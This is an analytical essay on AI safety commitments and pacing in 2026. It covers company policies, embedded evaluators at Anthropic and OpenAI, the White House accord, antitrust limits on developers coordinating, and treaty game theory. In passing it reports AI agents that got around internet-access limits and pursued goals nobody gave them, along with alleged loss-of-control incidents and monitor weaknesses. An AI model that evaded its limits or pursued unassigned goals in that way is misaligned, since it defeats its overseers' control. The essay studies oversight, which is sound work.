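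The scores are therefore better evidence of what outsiders could confirm than of how the companies behaved. But a rival deciding whether to trust a company is also an outsider, and it could have confirmed very little about weight security. These promises were also fairly easy to keep and exposed the companies to little risk. Since companies left almost half of them undocumented, we should expect less from a promise that delays a company's progress by months. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, promises that fit each company's business and a public report on compliance, for instance six months after signing.

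The promises also depended on who was in office. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some, including Inflection AI, said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they withdrew.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of leading companies made a more demanding promise to governments. Each would publish the level of severe risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. An auditor can easily check whether a company has published a threshold, but it is much harder to know whether the company would stop on reaching it. Each company also chooses its own threshold, so a company that sets a lax one can keep its promise without doing much.

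Companies can also rewrite their unilateral promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous models through a series of AI Safety Levels. Anthropic originally promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy then in force lacked the full definition the company had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. Anthropic had also originally promised tests to warn of approaching danger, and these were missing.

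A promise that a company can revise by itself gives rivals weak evidence of what it will do under pressure, though the company may have good reasons to revise its policy as it learns more. State law has made such policies somewhat more binding. California's SB 53, a transparency law, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish and explain the change.

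### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026. In the earlier version, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

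Both clauses reduce exposure, the factor that most discourages a company from moving first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only a firm in the lead can gain time for safety work by slowing down alone. If that model is right, a promise to pause only with a lead rules out only pauses that would not help. It may also be more honest than an unconditional pledge, which misleads people if the company would abandon it in a close race. OpenAI's clause has a similar justification, since refusing a dangerous capability to one's own customers prevents less harm once criminals can get it elsewhere.

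The objection to Anthropic's clause is that it releases the company from its promise when competition is closest. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each promise to pause for safety only if they are at least three months ahead. If Alder is one month ahead, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams cut safety most when a race is close and everyone knows it.

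The condition also depends on how far behind the rival is, not on what it does. If Birch wants Alder to pause, it has to fall three months behind and hope that Alder agrees about the size of the gap. Promising to pause as well isn't enough. A commitment to match a rival's pause would protect both of them better, but each would need a way to see that the other had stopped.

OpenAI's clause could let safeguards weaken gradually. A developer might honestly consider a 5% increase in total risk too small to be meaningful, but if five developers relaxed their safeguards in turn and each raised the total by 5%, it would rise by about 28%. OpenAI must announce each change, which makes this easier to notice, and must keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, which limits how far it can relax them. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

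In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise does not require Anthropic to have a lead over its rivals, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, so a rival could not verify whether the condition had been met and a court would struggle to enforce the promise.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026. On 18 August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the final stage of training for models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. In late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other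 training and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic later delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027.

None of these developers waited for a rival to join before pausing, which is evidence against the claim that no developer will ever slow down alone. But most of the pauses followed security failures at the company that paused, and a company has its own reasons to fix a system that has just attacked somebody. Pausing to make repairs is different from slowing down in the expectation that rivals will too. Anthropic came closer to cooperation when it delayed its pre-training while asking the whole industry to slow down.

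Each company also decided when its pause began and what it covered, and rivals had to take its word for both. If Birch can't tell whether Alder's pause is full or partial, the pause does little to raise Birch's trust, even if Alder is sincere.

### What Amodei proposed and who agreed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

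He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He was not asking for a halt to training. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to study for signs of deception or loss of control. Current models show such behaviour, and he argued that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

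The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

That choice fits the five factors. Admitting evaluators takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks, but it does not require Anthropic to fall behind, so its exposure is low even if nobody follows. Limiting the speed of progress would expose it much more.

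Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. The Associated Press reported that he welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law before acting. He described pacing as rapid progress that is still slower than it could be. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this endorses the argument without adopting any policy. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

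| Developer | Promised in the essay or in reply | Endorsed | Done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | Limits on the speed of progress across the industry | Admitted six evaluators and delayed pre-training its next model |
| OpenAI | Evaluators with employee-like access | Pacing and federal safety standards | Signed agreements with four assessors, whose access is narrower |
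| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | Amodei's proposal | Google signed the White House accord |
| xAI | Nothing specific | Amodei's argument | Signed the White House accord |

Judging by Musk's later remark, the four may have agreed on little. If companies continue their research and slow only their releases, they will still use new models to develop the next ones, which is the process that worried Amodei most.

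Critics questioned whether developers should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages recklessness. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when it proposed the rules, and he argues against giving Amodei so much power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules for everyone.

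A leading company benefits from a slowdown that preserves its lead. This gives its rivals a reason to distrust the proposal, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. In terms of the five factors, the leader gains more from mutual restraint than its rivals do, so they may want something in return, such as access to its safety research.

Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy good practices to attract staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that new recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a safety practice influenced them, which would mislead rivals about its importance. He adds that the effect is usually good. His larger worry is that a company racing to superintelligence to set an example also encourages others to race.

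### What the evaluators at Anthropic can see

An outside evaluator traditionally receives a finished model and tests it for a limited time. An embedded evaluator can also examine how the developer trained the model and whether staff follow the safeguards they describe. Amodei wants evaluators to check this "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose its evaluator, METR, whereas a bank can't choose its supervisor.

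Outsiders had already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In February 2026 the company argued in a report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report, using some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which does not mean that METR thought the risk was high.

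On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal.

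Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague. Anthropic withholds architectural details for fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluators' work.

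Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest of the company's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

These terms came out of a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this, for fear of losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. The fear is reasonable, but an evaluator may need information that a company regards as secret to judge a risk. For instance, an evaluator who can't see a model's architecture has to trust the company about any danger that depends on that architecture.

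### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, which OpenAI said it had fixed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, that the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed.

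On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce for the next stage, each with its own questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), while Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Depending on the question, assessors may see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training.

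Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential. This right is an improvement on the summer, when METR and Redwood could not reveal what had been removed from their report.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
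|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | A few questions for each assessor |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can speak freely only to pre-approved staff |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages and material outside the agreed questions |
| Right to describe the limits | METR can publicly dispute removals | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions of its work |

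Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on Apollo's approved list. An employee worried about the company may well stay silent under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

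Altman had promised evaluators with employee-like access, and an assessor who can't read internal messages or speak freely to most colleagues does not have that access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion, though he praises the choice of assessors and is glad that OpenAI acted without being forced to. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The programme may well satisfy the accord commitments, which are weaker than that pledge.

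The evaluators at both companies examine safety practices, incidents and particular dangers. Nobody has announced that they will also report how fast either company is improving its models. Checking a pacing agreement would require other facts, such as when a training run began, how much computing power it used and whether the company had used the new model to help develop its successor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cheating becomes more tempting the longer progress stays hidden, so a delayed report about safeguards would not be enough.

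METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each company only whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing any technical detail. The information barriers around its Anthropic team currently rule this out, and the companies would first have to agree on a pace.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control, which The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out:

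- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

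The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down. Complying with it is a much smaller burden than delaying a model, and the main American developers all accept that burden, so no signatory puts itself at much of a disadvantage by complying. The accord is therefore easier to keep than an agreement on pacing, but keeping it will be little evidence of whether the companies would accept such an agreement.

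Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, which leaves much for the signatories to decide. One company could hire an auditor to read its policies while another let an auditor attack its systems, and both would have kept the promise. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could narrow such differences.

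When they met administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they would put the internal controls in place (CNA, 2026). They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Their promise about the board is weaker, saying only that they "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

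Outsiders should be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline. They will find it harder to judge whether the auditor had enough access, unless the company allows the auditor to say so, as OpenAI has allowed Apollo.

The accord imposes no penalty on a company that misses a date. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, and it gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. Enforcement depends on embarrassment, pressure from the White House and the possibility of a law. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

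Experience in other industries suggests that government oversight matters to self-regulation. Askell and colleagues compare two programmes in the United States. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because the institute works with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. The accord, like Responsible Care, lacks this backing. Nuclear plants differ from chemical factories in many other ways, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

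For now, legal pressure on the signatories comes from outside the accord. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its models. Such a lawsuit can lead to penalties for causing harm or breaking state law, but it can't force a company to keep its promise to the White House to hire an auditor.

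## When competition law permits developers to coordinate

Developers can be sued for cooperating on safety as well as for neglecting it. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI). The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

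According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, makes much the same distinction.

### How a court would judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the Act only to unreasonable restraints. A court would examine a deal between Alder and Birch in three steps.

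1. The court asks whether they agreed at all. An informal understanding counts, but decisions that each made separately do not.
2. If they agreed, the court asks whether the deal is of a kind that almost always harms competition, such as fixing prices or limiting output, and has no wider joint project behind it. Such deals are illegal *per se*, which means that the court condemns them without studying their effects.
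3. The court judges any other deal under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition. The companies can answer that the deal also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive deal would have done the same.

The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the court saw no other purpose in the agreement, a safety motive would be unlikely to make it lawful. The firm thinks a court would view a promise to fund safety research jointly very differently if each company still set its own timetable.

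The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do poor and dangerous work. The Court replied that Congress chose competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a defendant can't argue that competition itself is unreasonable. Under the rule of reason, judges consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public.

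This makes pacing harder to defend, because the usual argument for it is that competition makes developers reckless. Alder and Birch would do better to argue that their deal improves competition, for instance because a common safety test lets customers compare products. The Court allowed for that kind of argument in 1978, when it said that ethical rules may promote competition.

The engineers' case concerned a ban on price bids, and a judge might be more willing to allow a deal to prevent mass deaths. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about college sport, the Court again refused to relax the Act for a socially valuable aim and suggested that the defendant take its argument to Congress. Developers would also risk large damages, because private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe them $600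 million.

European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause that all the leading developers joined might fail the last condition. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

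### Five forms of coordination

| Form | Example | Legal risk in the US | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Alder tells Birch how an attacker got past its safeguards | Low | The information is technical and reveals no prices or plans |
| Common test standards | Both use the same test for help with biological weapons | Fairly low | Customers can compare products, but the test may suit whoever wrote it |
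| Joint standards body | A body that both belong to certifies auditors | Moderate | Members could use it to exclude rivals |
| Agreed release conditions | Neither releases a model until it passes the test | Fairly high | A test that nobody can pass keeps new products off the market |
| Agreed limit on speed | Both cap the computing power they use for training | Highest | The deal directly limits output and innovation |

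The ranking is approximate, since a deal's details can change its place. Sharing findings has the most official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. Incident reports and model vulnerabilities can resemble that information, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, but the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

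Release conditions are harder to classify. Amodei has suggested checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would need to pass alignment tests before its developer went further. Such a condition works much like an ordinary product standard if developers can meet it within weeks, but like a year's pause if it takes them a year.

The coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed is legally riskier than a release condition, because a failed test at Alder would oblige Birch to stop even if nobody had found a problem with Birch's model. It would be legally safer for Alder to publish the result and for Birch to decide alone how to respond. Birch might well stop, especially if the result raised its estimate of the danger, but Alder could not count on that.

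### Holding back without an agreement

Developers can sometimes lawfully restrain one another without a deal. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace their development without a contract. American courts call this conscious parallelism and do not consider it illegal by itself.

Steps that would make restraint among rival developers more stable can also be evidence of an illegal agreement. Fudenberg and Koh want firms to reveal their internal progress, but antitrust lawyers advise rivals to keep their plans private. A firm that publicly promises to slow down if a competitor does makes its intention common knowledge, but a plaintiff may call the promise an offer and the competitor's reply an acceptance. Sending the information through an evaluator such as METR wouldn't necessarily help, since companies can form an illegal agreement through a go-between.

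The subscribers' lawsuit relies on this kind of evidence, citing the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September and the July statement by AI staff. The replies endorsed pacing without naming a speed or a date, so they are weaker evidence of a deal than a signed document would be.

### Exemption, guidance or neither

Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that the work could begin without one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the company needed no waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google. But in October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.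 Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two activities. Companies can do a lot of joint safety work under existing law, but a joint slowdown probably needs new protection.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and the department was considering new guidance. Neither man said that rival developers could agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

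The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collects answers from antitrust experts on whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection.

- Some wanted no exemption, because existing rules can already separate real safety work from collusion. One of them preferred regulation in advance, since developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.
- The most common answer was no exemption, but guidance from the agencies. One expert in this group recalled that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.
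- At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without it.

Another expert objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts itself and published their answers without names, so the collection is little evidence of how common each view is in the profession.

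Companies have few guidance documents to rely on. The Biden administration withdrew the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and no replacement had appeared by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter by the commentator aicentral. A developer can instead ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July and on 5 August withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter doesn't stop subscribers or state governments from suing, though a court may find it persuasive.

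Only Congress can create a new exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese espionage. Their exemption would protect the kind of cooperation that already has the least legal risk. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to change that bill in late November, so an earlier draft is a poor guide to the final text.

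Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* raises the possibility that the September accord, which has its signatories meet regularly on standards, will work like a waiver. The accord may well make the administration less likely to sue, but it gives little protection against anyone else. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had tacitly approved their scheme.

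A law that slowed every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its rivals. Developers could therefore lawfully observe the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose, even though agreeing privately to the same wait might be illegal. Companies can also legally lobby together for such a law.

### The planned standards body

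In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a US-based standards body for AI. He wrote that it could be a public-private partnership or an industry self-regulator, and gave FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms, as an example (Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026)). A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting since that month, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Sam Altman said that the leading developers had to create a body even if the government did not support it.

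The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch the group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA had publicly opposed new oversight.

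Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up an AI safety organization, according to the Chinese report *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The organization would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The founders had not decided who could join or whether the organization would test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though these developers could be included later if their models became more capable.

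Without a government supervisor, the AI body would lack much of what makes FINRA work. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. That supervision has also helped financial self-regulators defend themselves against antitrust claims. Nobody has explained how the AI body would punish a member, and a developer that disliked its rules could presumably stay out.

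### Protecting incumbents

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported his personal opinion that these companies want barriers that protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez of Cohere makes the same charge.

Incumbents have misused safety standards before. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that an influential safety code might allow plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The concern that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes was real, but the steel makers also wanted to protect their sales. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head,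 Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give one of the steel makers immunity from a plastic maker's antitrust suit.

Lehane responds to such suspicions by saying that rivals in other industries, such as airlines, have often helped one another with safety. This is a good argument for sharing findings, but a weaker one for agreeing to limit development, since airlines do not usually agree to fly less. A better reply is that a standards body without an exemption can still face lawsuits like the plastic maker's. Ferguson's suspicion is strongest when companies ask for an exemption as well as a standards body.

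The founders could answer more of the charge by changing the body's design. The rules could cover any model above a capability threshold, whoever built it, so they would not apply to a small developer far behind the frontier. They could specify the result a safeguard must achieve and let each company choose the method. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together had three of eleven votes, they could not pass a rule alone. The rules could apply to developers of open models only after those developers had seats. An independent panel could hear appeals from companies that failed a test. Members could send confidential data to the body's staff instead of to one another and keep setting their own release dates, which would also reduce the antitrust risk.

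Four hundred scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for a body with some of these features. They consider voluntary commitments insufficient and want industry-wide standards for containing AI systems, independent supervision and public reports of serious incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), a Hungarian report. Public reports would make it harder for members to hide their own failures while holding competitors to strict rules. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, because he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes.

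## Agreements between states

A standards body in the United States can't make rules for developers in China. The two governments would have to agree first, and no higher authority could force either to comply.

### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

States choose whether to join a treaty, and most treaties let them leave. In 2002, the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences after giving the required six months' notice. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member does better by leaving or cheating.

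In a simple example, ten similar states can each limit AI development. Each state that does so gives up 10 units of benefit, and the safety it adds is worth 3 units to every state, including itself. A state acting alone would therefore lose 7 units overall, but if all ten acted, each would receive 30 units and give up 10, for a net gain of 20.

A treaty among these states would attract only four members. Each would receive 12 and give up 10, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other three would each receive only 9 for the 10 they gave up, so they would abandon the treaty too. The state that left would then lose its net gain of 2. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it already receives 12 without giving anything up and would net only 5 as a member.

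| Value of one state's limit to each state | States that join | Each member's gain | Each state's gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

This is Barrett's most discouraging result. Without some further device, a treaty attracts everyone only when it achieves little.

One such device is a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified it. If the clause required all ten states, any state that stayed out would lose its gain of 20. But the other nine would still gain 17 each by going ahead without the tenth, which would gain 27 without joining. The tenth state might well guess that the others would drop the clause.

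Trade measures penalize states that stay out. The tenth state saves 7 by refusing to join, so it will join if the members can impose a penalty greater than 7. A few members can't impose a penalty that large, however. If each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 1, a state gains by joining only when eight others have already joined. A clause that delays the treaty until nine states have ratified it helps them reach that number, because no state bears any costs before then.

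Milder terms can also attract more states. If the members could impose a penalty of only 5, a treaty with the full limit would still have four members. With a limit half as strict, at half the cost and half the benefit, staying out would save a state only 3.5, less than the penalty, so all ten would join. The ten states would gain 100 in total, compared with 50 under the stricter treaty after subtracting the outsiders' penalties. This calculation assumes that half the restraint brings half the safety. That assumption is weak for AI, because a slower race could end in the same catastrophe a year later.

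### Montreal and Kyoto

Barrett compared two environmental treaties that used these devices very differently. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect only after at least eleven states accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members had to stop trading the chemicals with non-members, and later products that contained them. Richer members also agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, so members rarely had to carry out the threat to restrict trade.

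The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions. It too had a participation clause, but the threshold was low enough for the treaty to take effect in 2005 without the United States. It had no trade measures against countries that stayed out. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for that period. Canada withdrew from the treaty when it was going to miss its target.

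Design explains only part of the difference. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancers, even if no other country joined. The United States therefore had reason to act whatever others did. Replacing fossil fuels was much more expensive, and a trade measure would have had to cover almost everything made with energy.

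Advanced AI chips resemble CFCs in that only a few companies can make them. Members of an AI treaty could sell them to one another and refuse to sell them to outsiders. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China to stay ahead. That gives China no reason to accept safety rules unless doing so would get it the chips, in which case American officials would have to give up some of the advantage the controls are meant to protect.

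### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A known danger point can make a treaty much easier to keep. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 participants in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips that cost 10 cents to contribute and ten that cost €1. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players could propose a group target and make nonbinding pledges before deciding how much to contribute.

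If each player contributes 15 chips, the group just reaches the threshold. A player who then holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses more than €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Players still cooperated when they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

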